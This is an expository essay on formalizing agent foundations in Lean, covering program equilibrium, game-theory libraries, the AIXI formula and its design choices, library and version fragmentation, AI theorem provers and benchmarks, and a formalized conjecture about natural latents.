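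**Program equilibrium** is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the others' code. None of these libraries lists it. The definition should be short. The strategies would be Mathlib's codes, and the payoffs would depend on what each code outputs when run on the other's number, with some convention for programs that never halt. The recursion theorem then gives a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma above submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Formalizing FairBot would take more than this because FairBot searches for proofs.

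Nash's theorem covers finite games, so it doesn't apply in general to games in which players choose programs, since there are infinitely many programs. Infinite games may have no equilibrium. For example, suppose two players each name a natural number and the larger number wins. Against any fixed mixed strategy, the other player can win with probability as close to 1 as they like. Both players can't do this at once, so the game has no equilibrium. Existence theorems for infinite games therefore need further assumptions, and often a stronger fixed-point theorem such as Schauder's, which covers infinite-dimensional spaces.

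### No agreed definition of a game

In the thread that Cīrulis started, one user asked whether a single definition could cover all strategic games. Daniel Weber proposed a structure with agents, states, observations, actions and a reward that depends on the whole sequence of states. It can represent an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma if the state is the list of past moves. But it has no randomness, and Weber called it quite unusable in practice. Shreyas Srinivas argued that extending it would make it more complicated without covering every case, and that economists and computer scientists would have to learn an unfamiliar definition. Kim Morrison said that Mathlib welcomes applied mathematics of suitable generality, but that it has been hard to get agreement on definitions for such work.

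The Lean projects have since chosen different definitions. Lyu and Li make the type of players part of the game and use real payoffs, while Bei and colleagues keep the players separate and allow any type of payoff. The lean-eval problem numbers the players. Manthe's *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (2026) defines Gale–Stewart games, which are infinite games with a winner instead of payoffs. Lyu and Li's paper uses Mathlib's `stdSimplex` for mixed strategies, but the current version of their library, described in Reservoir's *Game Theory Formalization in Lean*, has its own definition.

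A second library is also named EconCSLib. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, reports that it has 986,391 lines of Lean, which language models wrote while formalizing research papers. People can check each paper's statements on a dashboard, but nobody systematically checks the shared definitions. Garg hopes to use the definitions of Bei and colleagues, who have experts in Lean and economics write the main ones.

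For finite games the differences mostly just add work, since translating between the definitions is routine. For infinite games they can change which profiles are equilibria. Suppose a player could switch to a strategy whose expected gains and expected losses are both infinite. In *Game Theory in Lean4*, the comparison with that strategy fails, so the current profile is not an equilibrium. A definition based on Mathlib's integral would give the strategy an expected payoff of 0, and the same profile could count as an equilibrium. A conjecture about agents with unbounded rewards could therefore be true in one library and false in another.

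The first version of the game theory library shows that a common definition can work for a large class of games. It translates each kind of game into a single structure of strategies, random outcomes and utilities, and defines equilibrium concepts for that structure. For Kuhn's theorem it uses a second general model, based on what players observe, and applies the result to four kinds of game. Srinivas's doubts were therefore too pessimistic for games with discrete randomness. Games in which players form coalitions share almost nothing with the common structure, so the library treats them separately.

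## Combining separate libraries in one statement

The game theory library could translate many kinds of game into one structure because the same project wrote all the definitions. Other definitions in agent theory have to combine work by people who never coordinated. AIXI is a good test case because there is demand for theorems about it. The series *AIXI Agent foundations* aims to make informal claims about AIXI's limitations rigorous, and the research organisation AIXI Labs models AI risks and safety measures with variants of AIXI. Martin Dvořák has already suggested formalizing AIXI's definition in Lean, in reply to de Wolf (2024), who asked Lean learners in *Project ideas* what they wanted to formalize.

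### The AIXI formula

Grigoryan (2026), in *AIXI and universal intelligence*, describes Marcus Hutter's AIXI as Solomonoff prediction combined with Bellman-optimal planning. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which contains an observation and a reward rₜ. Let U be a universal machine that reads a program q and the agent's actions and prints percepts. It must print each percept before it reads the next action. The weight of a history is

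w(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) begins with e₁…eₘ,

where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. If m is the last step, then at step k AIXI takes the action

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ).

The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. The steps before k are fixed at what happened, and AIXI learns because programs that contradict this experience drop out of w. The formula doesn't divide by the weight of the past, because dividing every option by the same positive number leaves the best option unchanged.

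With finite types A of actions and E of percepts, the planning part takes three lines of Lean:

```
noncomputable def plan (w total : List (A × E) → ℝ) : ℕ → List (A × E) → ℝ
  | 0,     h => total h * w h
  | n + 1, h => ⨆ a : A, ∑ e : E, plan w total n (h ++ [(a, e)])
```

Here `total h` adds up the rewards from step k onwards, and the natural number counts the remaining steps. AIXI takes an action that attains the outermost maximum. Almost all the difficulty is in defining w.

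The following table lists the closest existing Lean definition for each part of the formula.

| Part | Closest Lean definition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Universal machine | `eval` in Mathlib | `Code → ℕ →. ℕ` |
| Universal machine on bitstrings | decompressors in Milovanov's library | partial functions on `List Bool` |
| Program length | length of a list, in Lean itself | `ℕ` |
| Sum of the weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) | infinite sums in Mathlib | `ℝ≥0∞` |
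| Environment that answers actions | `feedback` in Lean Machine Learning | `Kernel ((Iic n → A × O) × A) O` |
| History | Lean Machine Learning | `Iic n → A × O` |
| Sum of rewards | finite sums in Mathlib | `ℝ` |
| Maximization | `⨆` in Mathlib | `ℝ` |

Every part of AIXI has a counterpart in Lean's libraries, but two of the counterparts don't fit. The existing universal machines receive their whole input at the start, whereas AIXI's machine U has to take in actions while it runs. Lean Machine Learning's environments respond to actions one at a time, but their probabilities must sum to 1, and AIXI's weights form only a semimeasure, so their sum can be less than 1.

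### Routine links and design decisions

| Link | Work required |
|---|---|
| Histories as functions, lists and bitstrings | routine |
| Weights in `ℝ≥0∞` as real numbers | routine |
| Existence of a universal interactive machine | longer proof by a known method |
| How the machine reads actions | design decision |
| Programs that stop printing | design decision |
| Length of the agent's future | design decision |
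| Ties between actions | small design decision |

The routine links still need some care. Mathlib's conversion from `ℝ≥0∞` to the real numbers sends infinity to 0, so someone has to prove that w is finite before converting it. Similarly, `⨆` returns 0 for an unbounded set of real numbers, which can arise only with infinitely many actions.

U could read actions from a second input tape. Alternatively, w could be defined without machines, as a mixture of all lower semicomputable environments weighted by simplicity. The two definitions should agree up to a constant factor, as they do for Solomonoff's prior. But a constant factor can change which action is best, so a theorem that AIXI takes a particular action could hold under one definition and fail under the other.

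The treatment of programs that stop printing can also change the agent's behaviour. Suppose there are two steps, the actions are left and right, and only two programs fit the agent's experience:

| Program | Weight | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1/4 | 1 after each move left, 0 after each move right |
| Q | 1/2 | 1 if the first move is right, otherwise 0, and then nothing more |

Hutter's formula includes only programs that print all the percepts up to step m, which excludes Q. Moving left first is worth (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and moving right first is worth (0 + 1)/4 = 0.25, so AIXI goes left. If we instead count each reward as soon as a program prints it, moving left first is still worth 0.5, but moving right first is worth 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the agent goes right.

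Hutter's formula in effect gives a stuck program a total reward of 0. If all rewards were negative, the agent would therefore prefer actions after which programs get stuck. AIXI Labs lists how to turn the universal distribution into a probability measure among its open questions, so people who formalize AIXI have no established answer to use. A Lean definition should take w as an input, as `plan` does, so that variants can share the planning part.

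The agent's future could end at a fixed step m or continue forever with discounted rewards. An infinite future requires either a limit of finite plans or a measure on infinite histories. Mathlib constructs such a measure with the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which again requires probabilities that sum to 1.

Argmax may not give a single action, so ties need a rule. The simplest solution is to prove theorems about every policy that always chooses a best action.

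### Different types for the same object

Even a fair coin has several representations in Lean. In Mathlib it can be a `PMF`, which assigns each outcome a weight in `ℝ≥0∞`, a measure on the two outcomes, or a point in `stdSimplex` with real coordinates. In mdplib the coin's probabilities can be rational numbers. Converting between these representations is routine, and Mathlib already turns a `PMF` into a measure. Transferring a theorem takes more work, because someone also has to convert the expectations, independence assumptions and conditional probabilities it uses.

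The difference is more serious for infinite histories. A `PMF` can't represent an endless series of fair coin flips, because each sequence has probability 0. The first version of the game theory library uses `PMF` throughout, and its documentation on Reservoir lists measure-theoretic probability as a non-goal. It can describe two AIXI agents playing for ten rounds, but it can't express the claim that they cooperate forever with probability 1.

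Programs also have several encodings. Mathlib assigns each program a number, but the count of binary digits in that number is a poor measure of the program's length. The pairing function squares the larger of its two inputs, so each additional `comp` can double the number of digits. Mathlib's standard program for the constant 10 applies `succ` ten times to `zero`, and its number has about 3,000 binary digits. A simplicity prior based on these numbers would give this trivial program a weight of about 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Milovanov's bitstring programs avoid this problem. Complexitylib has its own machine model and conventions, so a version of AIXI with limited computing time would need another translation.

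### Different versions of Lean and Mathlib

A Lean project uses one version of Lean and one revision of Mathlib, and all the libraries it imports have to work with both. In early December 2026 the latest stable version was Lean 4.36.0. These are the versions that some relevant libraries used, according to their pages on Reservoir:

| Library | Lean version |
|---|---|
| Milovanov's library | 4.36.0 |
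| Mathlib and CSLib | 4.36.0-rc2 |
| `formal_conjectures`, a collection of open problems | 4.33.1 |
| Lyu and Li's library on Nash's theorem | 4.30.0 |
| First version of the game theory library, in June | 4.30.0 |

Two libraries can also use the same version of Lean but different revisions of Mathlib. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured CSLib and Tau Ceti on Lean 4.36.0-rc2, but they depended on different Mathlib revisions. The ending "rc2" marks a release candidate, a trial version published before the stable one.

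*Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) gives the best evidence of how many projects an upgrade can break. It describes an archive that keeps separate projects working with a common version of Lean and Mathlib. Upgrading from Lean 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 broke 44 of the archive's 59 projects. A later upgrade broke only 3 of 148, but upgrading from 4.34.0-rc1 to the stable 4.34.0 broke 97 of 191.

AI agents did most of the repairs, with some follow-up work, and the archive passed its checks again after the last of these upgrades. Old versions therefore create recurring work but are not a serious barrier. An active maintainer can also keep up with new Lean releases, as Milovanov's library moved from Lean 4.31.0 in June to 4.36.0 in November.

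### Mathlib's review and the supply of AI-written code

If the missing definitions were in Mathlib, nobody would have to connect them separately. But Mathlib's expert reviewers, who also judge the quality of proofs, have limited time. thequantummilkman reports in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* that the number of contributions awaiting review is rising, partly because of AI coding tools, but could not find statistics on the trend.

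A forum exchange from February 2026 shows why more AI-written code doesn't automatically help. In *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, Paris (2026) offered the community about 28,800 lines that AI agents had written under his direction. David Loeffler found that many of the results duplicated Mathlib, others were stated without proof, and one supposed identity was defined as `True`. Paris replied that the repository had 981 proved theorems and that he had deliberately left about 190 known results unproved for agents to work on later.

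Loeffler described Mathlib's reviewers as "distinctly overworked". Johan Commelin, speaking for himself, thought that AI-generated code should be shown to be useful in projects that depend on Mathlib before it enters Mathlib itself. By that standard, an AI-written definition of AIXI would first need users in those projects.

Kim Morrison and Commelin proposed a separate library without human review, called "merely true". As thequantummilkman describes it, the library would accept any contribution from an approved account if it compiled without `sorry` or new axioms. After each Lean upgrade, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled and hope that AI agents would repair and restore it. Lean Pool's experience suggests that some upgrades would lead to deletions in at least half of the projects.

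The blogger would rather keep broken files and replace the failed proofs with `sorry`. This would also let the library include known theorems that provers can't yet prove. Either version would collect lemmas quickly. But because the library would allow duplication, it could end up with many incompatible definitions of an environment, a problem AIXI already has.

### Lean Pool, Tau Ceti and CSLib

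Lean Pool is more selective and accepts only finished formalizations of named results. AI checks whether the formal statements match the project's claims. Ilin counted 211 projects in Lean Pool, with about 3.2 million lines in total. People wrote the proofs in 70 projects, AI in 102, and both in the other 39. One project covers Gödel's incompleteness theorems and provability logic. A researcher can import several projects without worrying about version conflicts, but according to Lean Pool most are independent of each other, so the theorems connecting them may still be missing.

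Tau Ceti is meant to be a single coherent library. AI writes and reviews all the mathematics, while people write the roadmaps that determine what to build and the review criteria, which include checks for wrong formalizations and vacuous statements. The library follows Mathlib's design decisions and is kept up to date with its latest revisions. Tau Ceti's developers won't submit material to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may adopt it.

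Tau Ceti grows far faster than a library with human review. Asher and Pellegrino counted 6.5 million lines in it, nearly three times as many as in Mathlib. Reservoir's *TauCeti* page lists nine packages that depend on it, including lean-eval.

A researcher in agent foundations could propose a Tau Ceti roadmap for AIXI. Tau Ceti is meant for foundational mathematics, roughly what graduate students at a specialist conference would know, and recent research goes in separate projects. Solomonoff's theorem and the Bellman equation would clearly qualify, but a new conjecture about AIXI would belong in a project that imports them.

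There is reason to doubt AI review, though. In *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) had AI models review their own AI-written library using slightly adapted versions of Tau Ceti's criteria for code quality. GPT-5.6 Sol raised about 300 objections, and Claude Opus 5 acted on slightly more than half of them. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed the revised code in a new session and raised over 450 more.

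AI reviewers were more consistent at checking whether formal statements matched the written ones, especially after Clason and colleagues gave each statement its own file. Three later rounds, each covering more than 200 items, found one mismatch in total. A newer model did these reviews, which may explain part of the improvement.

AI review also costs money. Ilin reports a median estimated price of $0.20 for Lean Pool's early reviews, but $89.03 for six reviews by a newer service, which has since been paused. Tau Ceti has switched off automatic reviews for now, so someone has to start each one by hand.

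AI-written libraries can also be harder to build on. Asher and Pellegrino found that 14% of Tau Ceti's declarations were private, compared with 1.1% of Mathlib's. Other files can't use private declarations. Only 3.2% of Tau Ceti's declarations were instances, compared with 10.7% of Mathlib's. Instances let general theorems apply automatically to particular structures. AI authorship may not be the cause of these differences, since the libraries also differ in age and purpose. But purpose alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because only 3.3% of declarations are private even in the one-off proofs that Mathlib's community keeps outside the main library.

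CSLib is closer to Mathlib in its methods. Its founders come from universities, Amazon, Google DeepMind and the organisation that develops Lean. Barrett and colleagues want CSLib to have a unified collection of models of computation, including probabilistic computation and interactive protocols. AIXI's universal machine would fit in that collection because it exchanges actions and percepts with an agent.

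CSLib is still small, with 49,000 lines in Asher and Pellegrino's count. CSLib Frontier, an AI-written library that builds on it, has 1.8 million lines. However, 18.7% of CSLib Frontier's declarations are private, compared with 4.1% of CSLib's.

### One library or many

The main advantage of an integrated library is that someone has already connected its parts. Barrett and colleagues attribute much of Mathlib's impact to this. Integration also makes definitions more trustworthy. If theorems about learning, planning and games all depend on the same definition of an environment, an error in that definition is more likely to cause visible problems. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) cites Terence Tao's argument that as proofs become abundant, the bottlenecks will increasingly be checking them and fitting them into a field's established theory. People do part of this work as they extend an integrated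 library.

Smaller libraries let experts in a field choose the definitions. Clason and colleagues favour this approach for inverse problems. In their library, AutoIP, people check that formal statements match the written ones but don't read the proofs. Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* also promises general definitions checked by people.

Separate libraries can also serve conflicting purposes. For instance, mdplib uses rational probabilities so that its algorithms can run, while theorems about infinite histories need measure theory. When researchers still disagree about a definition, as they do about AIXI's missing weight, changing it in a small library doesn't break thousands of other files.

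For AIXI, a small library that imports the existing ones is the better choice for now. Its maintainers would need to prove theorems that connect it to other libraries, and Clason and colleagues give an example. AutoIP and Tau Ceti both define the Moore–Penrose inverse, which gives the best approximate solution of a linear equation. Tau Ceti's version is for finite-dimensional spaces and is defined everywhere, while AutoIP's also covers infinite-dimensional spaces, where it may be defined only on part of the space. Both satisfy the same four equations, and Tau Ceti has a proof that at most one map does, so they agree wherever both are defined, and no step-by-step comparison of the two constructions is needed.

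AIXI's weights w, like Solomonoff's prior, are at least a constant fraction of every alternative in their class. This property doesn't determine w completely, but a theorem that assumes only it would apply to every such w, whichever library defines w.

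## What AI provers do when the library lacks the background

No Lean library defines AIXI, so a prover working on a theorem about AIXI can't look up the definition or any lemmas. Whether it can still prove the theorem depends on how well it can write the definition and lemmas itself.

### Why the library might be the bottleneck

Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, make a strong case that missing background is the main obstacle. They want researchers to autoformalize whole theories instead of single statements, because nobody can write a statement in Lean before the definitions it uses exist. They illustrate this with a Lean version of Euclidean geometry:

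| Layer | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | basic notions and their axioms | points, "on the same side of a line" |
| 1 | definitions built from these | angles, triangles |
| 2 | tools | notation, lemmas, tactics |
| 3 | target theorems | Pythagoras's theorem |

The best method reported succeeded on 71.4% of the statements in layer 3, but people had already written layers 0 to 2, which no method at the time attempted.

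Earlier projects support the argument. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project that checked a theorem in condensed mathematics, had to formalize substantial parts of that field before anyone could state the theorem. An AI-assisted formalization of a strong version of the prime number theorem took only three weeks, but Mathlib already had the complex analysis that the proof uses, and human experts had divided the proof into small lemmas beforehand.

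Min and colleagues also point out that hard problems often require new concepts. For example, Galois's proof that no formula with roots solves every equation of degree five depends on the concept of a group. This applies especially to agent foundations, which still lacks many of the concepts it needs.

Provers also depend on libraries because developers train them on existing formal proofs, and many provers search Mathlib while they work. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) measured how much this searching helps in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. They gave 100 problems from a university mathematics competition to Claude Opus 4.5 and added features to the system one at a time. The largest gain came from letting the model revise its proof after seeing Lean's error messages, and the next largest from letting it remember failed attempts. Tools for searching Mathlib and the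 web helped less, even though most errors came from misusing or misidentifying Mathlib's theorems and tactics.

However, Mathlib already has nearly all the background for competition problems, so the experiment measures how useful it is to find existing material. It gives little evidence about what happens when the material doesn't exist.

### How lean-eval works

The lean-eval benchmark gives more direct evidence. A contributor writes a theorem in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the organizers review the statement before adding it. Anyone can then submit a proof. A program called comparator checks that it proves exactly the original statement, and two independent proof checkers must accept it. The organizers don't judge whether the proof is readable or reusable.

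Solvers can use everything in Mathlib. They generally have to write anything else a proof needs and include it in the submission, though the current rules in Lean's documentation also let them import three other large libraries. One of these is Lean Pool, which has grown to 406 projects and 14.9 million lines. Problem statements can't use these three libraries.

In early June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led Lean's leaderboard with 45 solved problems. By September 2, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover was first with 264, and the leaderboard still showed that total on November 23. The problems Axiom Prover solved include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and the existence of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which was an open question for decades. The leaderboard also displays four numbers, the largest of which is 304, with no labels and no explanation on the page or in the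 project's documentation, so it's unclear what share of the benchmark the 264 solved problems represent.

### Three theorems with missing background

Three of the solved problems are close to the mathematics of agents, and Mathlib lacked important background for each of them:

| Theorem | What Mathlib lacked | Solved by |
|---|---|---|
| Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium | game theory and Brouwer's theorem | Seed Prover (May 25), Aleph Prover (May 28), Aristotle (May 29), an unnamed model (June 2) |
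| Turing machines compute exactly the recursive functions | the conversion of machines to recursive functions | Seed Prover and Aristotle (June 22), Tau (July 1) |
| A machine can multiply integers in time O(n log n) | nearly all theorems about running time | Axiom Prover |

For Nash's theorem, LeanEval supplied short definitions of a game and an equilibrium, but solvers had to provide all the lemmas. By early June, Seed Prover had also solved the benchmark's problems on Brouwer's, Kakutani's and Schauder's fixed-point theorems, so it could prove the fixed-point theorem needed for Nash's theorem as well as the argument that uses it.

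The multiplication problem required much more new material. Its statement on Lean's leaderboard uses the same machines as Mathlib's definition of polynomial time. A solution must give a machine that multiplies any two binary numbers and prove that its running time grows no faster than n log n, where n is the length of the input. For an input of a million digits, school multiplication takes about n², or 10¹², steps, while n log n is about 2 · 10⁷ with a base-2 logarithm. The n log n bound also allows a constant factor, which can be large.

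Axiom Prover had to construct a machine for a sophisticated modern algorithm and bound its running time with almost no help from Mathlib. Proving that an agent's policy runs in polynomial time is usually a much easier task of the same kind.

Provers solved these problems before anyone added the missing lemmas and links to Mathlib, which suggests that the gaps weren't holding provers back.

In another problem that Axiom Prover solved, the solver has to supply even the main definition, which is the Jacobian of a curve in algebraic geometry. The problem has a `sorry` in place of the definition, followed by theorems that the solver's definition has to satisfy. One of them is a universal property that determines the Jacobian up to isomorphism if the curve has a point with coordinates in the base field. If the curve has no such point, a trivial object would also satisfy the listed theorems, so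 anyone who wants to use the definition for those curves still has to read it.

A problem about agents could take the same form. For example, the prover might have to define an environment for AIXI and prove that it is universal.

### Known proofs and short definitions

Nash's theorem is the weakest of the three examples because formal proofs already existed. Lyu and Li's Lean proof had been public since September 2025, and Ramos and colleagues published theirs in Isabelle on May 7, 2026, less than three weeks before Seed Prover's solution. In April 2024, Floris van Doorn had reported on the Lean forum that one of his students, Joshua Wirtz, had formalized the step from Brouwer's theorem to Nash's. Some of this work may have been in the provers' training data, or they may have found it online.

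Later solutions to a problem also count for less than the first, because the leaderboard links to submitted proofs when they are public, and later solvers may have been able to study them.

The Turing machine problem is better evidence, because Mathlib's users had known about the missing half since 2020 but had not added it. However, Morrison supplied an outline of the proof. The multiplication theorem also had a published proof, although turning that proof into a machine with a verified time bound is a large task.

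The selection of problems is a more general limitation. According to Lean's introduction to the benchmark, theorems should be statable mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup", and preferably have a publicly available informal proof. A conjecture about AIXI would meet neither criterion, because AIXI's definition needs a universal interactive machine and nobody has proved the conjecture yet. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about missing lemmas and links, but weak evidence about missing definitions.

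The selection makes the results more impressive in another respect. The organizers typically dropped problems that Aristotle could solve with a single query, so the benchmark leaves out many of the easiest theorems.

The leaderboard also records only successes. According to the documentation for the results (Lean, 2026), someone who has never solved a problem has no entry, and submitters choose the prover's name and can leave out how they produced the proof. So we can't calculate how often provers fail when background is missing, or tell how much people helped with the successful proofs.

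### Building a whole theory

Other projects test whether AI can write the lower layers in Min and colleagues' table. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents to formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of more than 500 pages. In one week, the agents wrote 130,000 lines of Lean with 5,900 declarations. They worked like a team of programmers, with a shared repository, code review and a list of open issues. *Beyond the Library* (2026) puts the cost at $100,000 for about 340 main theorems, or roughly $300 per theorem.

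Two months later, *AutoformBot* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar system to 26 open-access textbooks, including books on analysis and probability. The resulting library, Atlas, has over 45,000 declarations and 500,000 lines. It averages about 1,700 declarations per book, compared with 5,900 for the combinatorics textbook, so it probably covers each book less thoroughly. Still, Min and colleagues' observation that nobody was attempting the lower layers was out of date within months.

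Textbooks make this easier, because their authors have already chosen the definitions and put the material in a sensible order. A research proof may rely on a large theory that nobody has formalized. In 2026, people dealt with this problem in two ways.

One example is Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. ChatGPT disproved it in May. The counterexample relies on global class field theory, a part of number theory whose proofs take more than 100 pages. According to Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Logical Intelligence, the company behind Aleph Prover, assumed the required theorem and within a week produced a complete Lean proof that it implies the counterexample.

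On June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a Lean proof without that assumption. He had guided the company's model Sol for three weeks while it wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean, including proofs of major theorems of global class field theory. By comparison, Mathlib had 2.3 million lines after nine years. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, ran a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025, when formalizing the global part still seemed a fantasy to him.

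Both methods can be used for theorems about agents. A prover can assume, for example, that a universal interactive machine exists, and prove a theorem about AIXI from that. The assumption still has to be stated correctly, but it can be proved later. A prover like Sol should also be able to write the missing background for AIXI, because it is far smaller than global class field theory.

### Organization, cost and reuse

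Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an even larger example. Claude's first attempts failed, even though it could use Mathlib from the start. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the theorem statements. Agents could see which results were still missing, work on them in parallel and reuse each other's proofs.

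Besides Mathlib, the run described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* used only 106 files adapted from two earlier projects. Claude agents stated and proved the 29,511 theorems in the final version, and the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line goal. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false statements early.

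The agents also underestimated their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

Writing this much background is expensive. The run used about six billion output tokens, which The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* values at $300,000, based on the public price of a comparable model. Few researchers in agent foundations could spend that on one theorem. Smaller projects cost much less. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

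Background written for one proof may also be less useful for the next. Claude proved several of the deep theorems behind Fermat's Last Theorem only in the special cases the argument needs, whereas a library like Mathlib would state them in general. The code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Buzzard nevertheless thinks AI-written formalizations are now robust enough for others to build on.

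A prover may also build a theory on a wrong definition. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a system that formalized a logic textbook. One of the book's rules lets a proof go from a claim about y to the same claim about everything, provided that y is arbitrary. The system at first left out the conditions that make this valid, and Lean accepted the definition. Without those conditions, one can start from "if y is even, then y is even" and derive "if y is even, then every number is even". Definitions of agents that search for proofs use rules like these, so the same mistake would produce theorems about agents that reason incorrectly.

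Established libraries reduce this risk. In July, Sol found a counterexample to Grothendieck's 60-year-old question about group schemes, and Claude Fable formalized it in 1,076 lines within four hours. Buzzard confirmed the result in less than five minutes because the statement used only concepts from Mathlib. If the prover had written its own definition of a group scheme, he would have had to check that definition too.

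### A conjecture about natural latents

One conjecture from agent foundations has already gone through this process. It is about natural latents, which come from research on the concepts that different agents would share.

A natural latent of two observations X and Y is a variable that accounts for what they have in common and can be determined from either one alone. Suppose someone picks one of two coins, which land heads 40% and 60% of the time, and flips it 1,000 times for X and another 1,000 times for Y. The choice of coin is very nearly a natural latent, because X and Y are independent given the coin, and either series is almost certain to identify it. A deterministic latent is a function of X and Y, while a stochastic one may involve extra randomness. The conjecture is that if an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose error is at most a constant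 factor larger.

The two kinds of latent have slightly different errors. For a stochastic latent V and a deterministic latent Γ, they are

I(X; Y | V) + I(V; X | Y) + I(V; Y | X) and I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y).

Here I(A; B | D) is the information A gives about B when D is known, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains when B is known. The claim is that there is a constant C such that, for all finite X and Y, some Γ has an error at most C times that of every V.

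John Wentworth and David Lorell thought they had a proof with C = 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it. In 2026 Lorell worked with AI models for about a month and obtained a Lean proof with C = 1771. Other researchers, also using AI, then lowered the constant to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7, each time with a Lean proof. A computer calculation outside Lean shows that C must be greater than 2.

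The statement needs very little beyond Mathlib. For a variable with finitely many values, entropy is a finite sum, which one could define in two lines:

```
noncomputable def entropy {α : Type*} [Fintype α] (p : α → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  -∑ a, p a * Real.log (p a)
```

Lean defines the logarithm of 0 as 0, which agrees with the usual convention for entropy. The other quantities follow from entropies; for example, I(X; Y | V) = H(X, V) + H(Y, V) − H(X, Y, V) − H(V). No Markov kernels or infinite sequences are involved. The proof of the bound of 698 also uses Hölder's inequality and maximal correlation, a measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other. None of the researchers said that missing library material was an obstacle.

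The difficulty was finding a proof. Another researcher had spent weeks on the same conjecture with Claude Fable, which repeatedly found and repaired flaws in its own argument but did not produce a finished Lean proof. That attempt failed and another succeeded with the same mathematics available in Lean, so the limit here was the prover and how people used it.

There is good reason to trust the formal statement, because a second researcher had already formalized the conjecture independently and without AI. A little extra code derived that version from Lorell's proof, and comparator accepted the result. An extension to more than two observations at first covered only a weaker kind of natural latent than intended. Its author had checked the definitions and was satisfied with them, but later noticed the problem and corrected it.

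Claude Opus 5 also helped to rule out a stronger version of the conjecture, in which Γ must leave no more dependence between X and Y than V does, and only the other two terms of the error may grow by a constant factor. In the counterexample it found, X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time, so they share 0.531 bits of information. V reveals X with probability 0.01 and otherwise reveals nothing.

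1. V reduces the dependence between X and Y by 1%, to 0.526 bits, and its other two terms add up to only 0.0047 bits.
2. A constant Γ leaves the full 0.531 bits of dependence, which is slightly too much.
3. For any other Γ, the other two terms add up to at least 0.469 bits, which is 100 times as much as for V.

Making V reveal X even less often raises this ratio without limit, so no constant works.

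The conjecture suited provers well because its authors had settled the definitions and published an attempted proof before anyone turned to Lean. One researcher who worked on the bounds said he didn't think the conjecture was particularly important compared with other problems in the same research programme. When Lorell announced the first proof, he had not yet studied in detail how it worked.

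## Whether definitions and correct statements are scarcer than proofs

Many questions in agent foundations may still lack definitions, which the natural-latents conjecture already had. If so, better provers and bigger libraries won't resolve them.

### A field still choosing its objects

Altair's essay *Agent foundations* gives the main reason to think definitions are what the field lacks. Researchers in the field study agents, which exist in the real world, but their methods are almost entirely mathematical, and they are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". Altair compares this with the early theory of computation. Once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to build, they could prove important results without making further observations of the world. He expects similar definitions to exist for corrigible agents, which are roughly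 agents that let people correct them or shut them down. After more than three years of work, he did not yet have a theory that made strong claims.

Critics of the essay reply that computation may be a lucky exception, since many intuitive ideas have never received a neat definition. They also object that a proof can't show that a definition fits real agents, so a researcher who never runs experiments could spend years on theorems about the wrong object. Altair answers that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality. This second objection makes good definitions look even scarcer, because they would need evidence that no prover can supply.

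Even a mathematician who sought funding in 2026 to write AI safety research in Lean thought the field lacked good definitions and conjectures more than it lacked proofs. The project's smallest budget set aside $3,000 a month for the mathematician's salary and $200 for AI, so human time would cost 15 times as much as the machine proofs.

The best reply is that the field already has definitions that people could formalize now. A quantilizer, for example, is an agent that picks at random from the best few percent of some ordinary range of actions, instead of always taking the best one. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Both have precise definitions and published theorems, so provers can have plenty to do even if the field lacks the definitions its researchers most want.

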